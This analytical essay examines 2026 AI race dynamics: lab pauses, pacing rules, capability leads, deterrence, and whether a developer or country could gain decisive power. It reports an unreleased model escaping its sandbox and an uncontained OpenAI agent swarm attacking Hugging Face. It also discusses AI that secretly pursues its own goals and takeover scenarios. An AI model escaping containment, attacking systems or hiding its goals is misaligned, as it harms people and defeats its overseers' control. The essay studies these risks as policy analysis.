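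In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

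In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers used it well.

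Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and do more to prevent theft and unauthorised distillation. These measures would hold followers back while the leaders slowed down.

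Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, but critics called the informal agreement a cartel. The idea already had support inside the companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, thezvi counts 1,224 employees of frontier developers who signed a letter on pacing.

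On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

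### Did rivals gain during the pauses?

The public data are too coarse to show whether a pause narrows the gap. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a two-week pause would set a developer back about half a point. OpenAI still set a new record with GPT-6 Astra soon after its August pause, and by 26 November its best public model had the same score as Anthropic's, about 174, according to Parekh.

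Anthropic's six-week delay can't have affected public scores yet, because it applies to a model that doesn't exist. The delay would set Anthropic back 1.6 points at its recent pace, or about twice that if it is now improving twice as fast. The faster pace may be realistic, because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI).

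The delay would hurt the leader much more if it came just before an explosion. Suppose the leader on the S-curve lost six weeks before the steep part and the follower didn't slow down. The time lead would fall from three months to six weeks. The leader would be at most 13 times as capable as the follower, instead of 140 times, and it would stay more than ten times as capable for less than three months.

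The clearest claim that a rival gained ground is about Mythos, a model Anthropic had already built. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held it back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public rankings are consistent with this, since OpenAI had matched the score of Anthropic's best public model by mid-April. But Anthropic probably lost more ground with customers than in technology, because it could still use Mythos in its own research and rivals had less opportunity to copy it.

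Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has really paused. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. In October, the company told investors that it had delayed training by more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches is sceptical, but believes Anthropic did change its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

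### Rules that slow everyone

Industry-wide rules can preserve the leader's time lead or remove it, depending on what they limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes speed limits on self-improvement in his principles for legislation. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work.

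Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is limited because companies can continue research with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

If everyone obeyed the rule, the leader would wait first and the followers later, so the time lead would stay about the same. If only the leader obeyed it, a 60-day wait would more than wipe out a three-month lead. Even a 14-day wait would use up 40% of it.

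Amodei also wants to block models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security have improved enough. The leader would have to stop at a threshold while followers caught up, as it would at a natural ceiling. Several developers might be ready to continue at about the same time if safety research were public, but if it stayed secret, the developer with the best safety methods would get past the threshold first.

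*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares the summer's slowdown to a caution flag in Formula 1, when drivers line up behind a safety car and may not overtake. The cars keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink. A capability threshold might have a similar effect, but no agreement forbids AI companies from overtaking. Siegler also mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release. Vetting would narrow the gap between public models, but it wouldn't slow research if the leader could use its model internally during the review.

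American companies can't slow down indefinitely unless China does too. Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. thezvi is less worried about China because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly if China has to push the frontier forward by itself (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A follower that has relied on copying would progress more slowly once it ran out of things to copy. A pause of a few months might therefore be safe for the United States even if a pause of several years wasn't.

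### Mergers and government projects

A merger between two developers would eliminate the gap between them. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A merger would be hard to arrange now. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth about $1.2 trillion, according to Parekh, so very few companies could buy either one, and competition authorities might object.

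Followers could also merge to catch the leader. According to Epoch AI's figures for December 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples, they could close a three-month gap in about seven months if they pooled all of it.

A government could go further and combine every leading company in the country. Together, the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, enough to do research about 2.6 times as fast as OpenAI alone. Combining them would eliminate the gaps between American companies but would probably widen the gap between the United States and China. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American government shuts down the trailing companies' AGI projects and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain. The Chinese government in the scenario also pools its companies'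 research.

Combining companies could make it harder to find a new approach if the current paradigm stopped producing progress. Five companies might try five different approaches, while a single project might concentrate on one or two. A national project would also need time to move staff, connect computer systems and agree on who was in charge. If it started in the middle of a fast software explosion, much of the explosion could be over before the merger was complete.

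An international project could also close the gap between countries, but the leading country would have to give up its advantage. It would also have to let its partners check what it was doing, which could reveal some of its methods. The leading country would have the most to lose while progress was fastest, so an agreement would probably be easier to reach before that phase or after progress had levelled off.

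## When would a wider gap give one developer decisive power?

Even a large lead in AI would give a developer decisive power only if the developer could turn better software into weapons, successful cyberattacks or factories before its rivals caught up or stopped it. A country could plausibly do this after a fast intelligence explosion. A company acting alone would find it much harder, mainly because its own government could intervene.

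### Bostrom's comparison of takeoffs and gaps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer, as KatjaGrace (2014) summarises it in *Superintelligence 7*, depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to strong superintelligence (the takeoff) and how much time separates the leading project from the next one.

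Bostrom estimated typical gaps from six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country was 49 months behind on the atomic bomb, 36 on the hydrogen bomb and 60 on missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The gap was only four months for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight.

If a takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second begins. If it lasts decades, many projects will take off at the same time, and none will be far ahead at any point. For takeoffs lasting months or a few years, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

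Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up with very different capabilities. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. After that point, the crossover, the AI does most of it and reaches strong superintelligence in another three months. A leader with a six-month head start would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. If the head start were one month, the rival would be two months past the crossover when the leader finished, and would need one more month to finish too.

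The leading American companies are now closer to one month apart than six, while China lags by about seven months on average. In Bostrom's example, a year-long takeoff would therefore leave several American companies close together and China far behind.

### What else the leader needs

A large capability gap is only the first of five things a leader would need for decisive power. The table gives what I consider the best argument on each side.

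| Requirement | Why the leader might have it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A large capability gap | Accelerating research turns a lead of a few months into a large ratio | Followers copy, or a shortage of chips slows the leader |
| Time to use it | AI could plan and design much faster than people | Factories and tests take months, and the gap may close once progress levels off |
| A route from software to power | Cyberattacks need no new factories, and AI could design new weapons | Rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons they already have |
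| Secure possession of its models | AI researchers can't be poached or bribed like human staff | A single theft could give a rival the same AI |
| The will to act | Waiting might let a rival become dominant instead | An attack could kill millions, and allies might fear being next |

Paul Christiano, in a guest section of Katja Grace's post, doubted that a small group could gain decisive power, because new technologies normally spread and a small group with better technology usually makes slower progress than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

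Today's companies would need a smaller gain because they are much larger. A 10,000-fold gain on $1 billion is worth $10 trillion. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute this year, so it would need a 200-fold gain to reach the same amount. In the earlier S-curve example, the leader's advantage peaked at 140-fold, but a 140-fold advantage in software wouldn't produce 140 times as many ships or power stations.

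One reply to Christiano was that the leader could gain decisive power without outproducing the world, by defeating the main armies or stealing what others produce. Commenters gave the example of Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the Spaniards had many local allies and brought diseases to which their opponents had no immunity. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find human allies too, for example by advising one side in a war.

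Christiano thought a rich firm was more likely to have its assets seized than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He also expected the world to be much better prepared by the time human-level AI looked close. But he agreed that a very fast and surprising jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage.

### From software to military power

Under the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, AI could help design new weapons of mass destruction, coordinate huge drone swarms or make battlefield information unreliable. A cyberattack might also disable a rival's ability to retaliate. In *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with that of nuclear weapons.

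Forethought imagines what would happen if the century that produced jet aircraft, radar, stealth, reconnaissance satellites and drones had run ten times faster. In eight months at that pace, a leading developer would make almost seven years of progress in military technology, which is much less than the time it took to build the large nuclear arsenals of the Cold War.

Nuclear weapons are the greatest obstacle to winning without heavy losses. If a rival launched 500 warheads and the leader's defences stopped 99% of them, five would still get through. Aschenbrenner argues that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile. But the leader would have to build the factories first, and a rival might notice.

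Cyberattacks would be faster, but their success would be uncertain because the leader couldn't fully test an attack on a rival's nuclear forces without risking discovery. Even if an attack disabled nine tenths of the rival's missiles, the rival could still do terrible damage by launching the rest.

The leader also has to keep its advantage to itself while it prepares. Bostrom points out that a human organisation struggles to keep secrets as it grows, while an AI system's parts could all share the same goals. He compares followers who are too far behind to copy the leader easily with a cyclist who has dropped out of the slipstream of the riders ahead. Selling AI to everyone would spread the advantage. KatjaGrace notes that AI systems could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone decisive power if different people control different copies.

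### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for those four years, but it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb.

Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly to threaten or launch a first strike. In 1946, the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its monopoly if an international agency took control of uranium mining and nuclear technology. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted.

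People disagree about whether the American nuclear advantage was ever decisive. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, one reader thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted Stalin to take the rest of Europe.

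If the second reader is right, the United States lacked the means to win, and its restraint is weak evidence of how a leader with better means would behave. A contributor to the forum discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the obstacle was political, because Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people when they couldn't see it as self-defence. By 1953, the contributor says, the Soviet Union had enough warheads to retaliate, so the chance was gone.

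Both explanations suggest that a lead must be very large before a democracy would use it. Bostrom argues that the drawbacks of acting shrink as the lead grows. If a country could disarm all its rivals at the press of a button without hurting anyone, moral and political objections would be much weaker. It might also persuade other countries to disarm voluntarily. Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends partly on what the leader is willing to do.

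Conspirators inside the leading country would have another reason to hesitate. Bostrom imagines 100 people who could seize power together. Sixty of them could exclude the other 40, and then 35 of the 60 could exclude the other 25. Any of the 100 might prefer to keep the existing rules rather than risk being excluded. A single AI system with one set of goals wouldn't face this problem.

### Could one country simply outgrow the others?

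Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* describes a way to gain decisive power without an attack. Until now, large economies have grown roughly exponentially, so being larger hasn't made an economy grow faster. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth may then get faster as the economy gets larger.

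Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve. If Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, its output after t years is:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

The growth rate at any time is kY, so an economy that is 50% larger has a 50% higher growth rate. The next table gives an example in which the leader starts with 60% of world output and a growth rate of 10% a year. The rest of the world trades freely among itself and follows the same curve.

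| Years from the start | Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share | Leader's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6.9 years |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 3.5 years |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 8 months |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 25 days |

Most of the change happens in the last year. If growth stopped accelerating when output was doubling every few years, the leader would have about two thirds of the world economy, far from complete domination. Davidson thinks technology might eventually allow an economy to double in weeks.

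Trade makes the first step harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with one another and had the same AI, their combined economy would be three times the size of the American one and would outgrow it. The leader, or a group of countries that trade together, therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks AI could raise the United States' share of world output to 70%. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share is 25%, so it can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3. That would bring the American share to about 73%, close to Davidson's figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

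Shared supply chains are a further problem, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. That would leave the leader's share unchanged, so it could still outgrow the others afterwards. It could also use the threat to get a better deal, or reduce its dependence gradually. I find this less convincing than the rest of his argument, because a leader that relied on a few foreign machines to make its chips might lose much more than everyone else.

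Davidson is most worried about copying. To stop it, the American government would have to prevent its companies from selling their best products abroad, at great cost to them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build robots. If they helped German factories, for example, the robots would be in Germany. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* was less worried because, if only AI systems knew the important secrets, there would be no human experts to leak them and no way to place a human spy among those who knew them.

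Such a policy would also be unpopular. Excluding friendly democracies from trade would make everyone poorer at first, including Americans. Allies might worry that a majority of the winning group could later exclude the minority in the same way. Davidson thinks an attempt is most likely if the United States and its allies want to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government.

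An economic lead might still disappear once technology reached its limits and other countries caught up, but claiming resources in space could make it permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. It isn't clear that a country with 90% of world output could claim so much without a fight, and Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis.

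### Would rivals act before it was too late?

A country that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to attack early. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first, then with missiles or other military action if those fail. They argue that this threat should deter countries from trying. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of a strike before the other side is ready.

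The theory works only if countries can see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons why they might not:

- **Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress.** Better algorithms matter too, and they are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.
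- **Progress could be too fast.** A country might make its breakthrough before its rivals had understood the first warning signs.
- **There are many places to watch.** At least a dozen American developers work on frontier models, some of them at several sites.
- **Spying can itself cause a crisis.** The information a country needs to monitor a rival is often the same information it would need to copy the rival's AI.

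On the S-curve used earlier, the leader goes from 3.5 to 35 times the follower's capability in three months. A rival that spent those three months checking its intelligence reports and agreeing on a response would face a gap ten times as large.

Acting faster would mean more false alarms. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real attempt at dominance, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm for 90% of the real attempts and 10% of the harmless projects. About two thirds of its alarms would then be false. Each false alarm could lead to an attack on a data centre that was only serving customers, followed by retaliation.

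The danger grows if both countries know this. One might attack because it expects the other to attack, even if neither is close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest improving communication and verification, and building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* agrees that states won't let a rival pull ahead unopposed, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would keep them from racing. It is unclear which actions would provoke sabotage, and sabotage might not stop progress for long. For example, destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. Peter Wildeford reaches a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

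*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to these critics in AI Frontiers, argues that countries have little choice, because Russia wouldn't feel safe just because the United States promised to use superintelligence peacefully. The reply singles out fully automated AI research as the most plausible path to dominance, which would at least give rivals something specific to look for. But automation has been increasing gradually, so rivals would have to decide how much automation is too much.

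Even unreliable deterrence could affect the outcome. A leader that thinks it has a 30% chance of being attacked may prefer to share its technology or accept inspections. But it may also hide its progress more carefully and try to finish sooner, which would make the final months more dangerous.

### Could a company overpower its own government?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, which it could try to get by outbidding its rivals for most of the world's chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors.

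The company would then control nearly all of the world's useful intellectual labour, but it would still lack factories, machines and buildings. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. Even if the company acquired $1 trillion worth, it would have to double that almost nine times to match the rest of the world. This would take about nine months if its capital doubled every month, just over two years if it doubled every three months, and almost nine years if it doubled every year.

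Davidson originally expected a doubling time of about a year after human-level AI arrived. He later decided that he should have considered the much better AI that would exist after a software explosion, which makes faster doubling more plausible. The company would still have to do all this before a rival matched its AI.

The leading developer would also need its government to let it continue. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to a takeoff. A government has police, courts and an army, and it can cut off a data centre's electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so a government could also pressure the chips' owners. The developer's employees live in the country, and some might refuse to take part.

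But governments could react too slowly. It took several leading physicists to get the Manhattan Project started, and Roosevelt remained sceptical of it for years. A government might also come to depend on the company's AI for defence and administration, so that shutting the company down would seriously harm the country.

The company's best chance may therefore be to work through the government. Kokotajlo describes a company gaining influence through lobbying and activism, which wouldn't require it to defeat an army. A few executives or officials could go further if they controlled the AI that had replaced soldiers and civil servants. They might then need very few people to obey them, whereas people who seized power in the past needed many.

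### Power without control

All of this assumes that the leader can control its AI. Amadori and colleagues say this assumption is the main difference between the dominance doctrine and what they call the extinction doctrine. Under both doctrines, progress is very fast and AI systems become enormously powerful. Under the extinction doctrine, developers lose control of those systems, so winning the race would bring the leader no power.

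The leading developer might not notice that it had lost control of its AI. A system could design excellent weapons while secretly pursuing its own goals, and the developer would believe it was gaining power until the system stopped obeying. OpenAI failed to contain the swarm of its agents that attacked Hugging Face this summer, even though the swarm was far less capable than the systems discussed here.

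Racing makes developers more likely to lose control of their AI if they gain speed by cutting back on safety work. Suppose a careful leader has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 90% chance of controlling its AI if it does. If it skips most of its safety checks, its chance of finishing first rises to 70%, but its chance of control falls to 60%. Its chance of gaining power it can use then falls from 45% to 42%. If its rival would have a 90% chance of control in either case, the chance that the winner builds an AI it can't control rises from 10% to 31%.

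Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are reasons to cooperate. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race could provoke a great-power war, lead to a loss of control, or undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

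This argument is strongest when both countries believe AI is difficult to control. A leader that is sure it can control its AI and expects to finish before anyone can attack would still be tempted to race, though it might be wrong about both.
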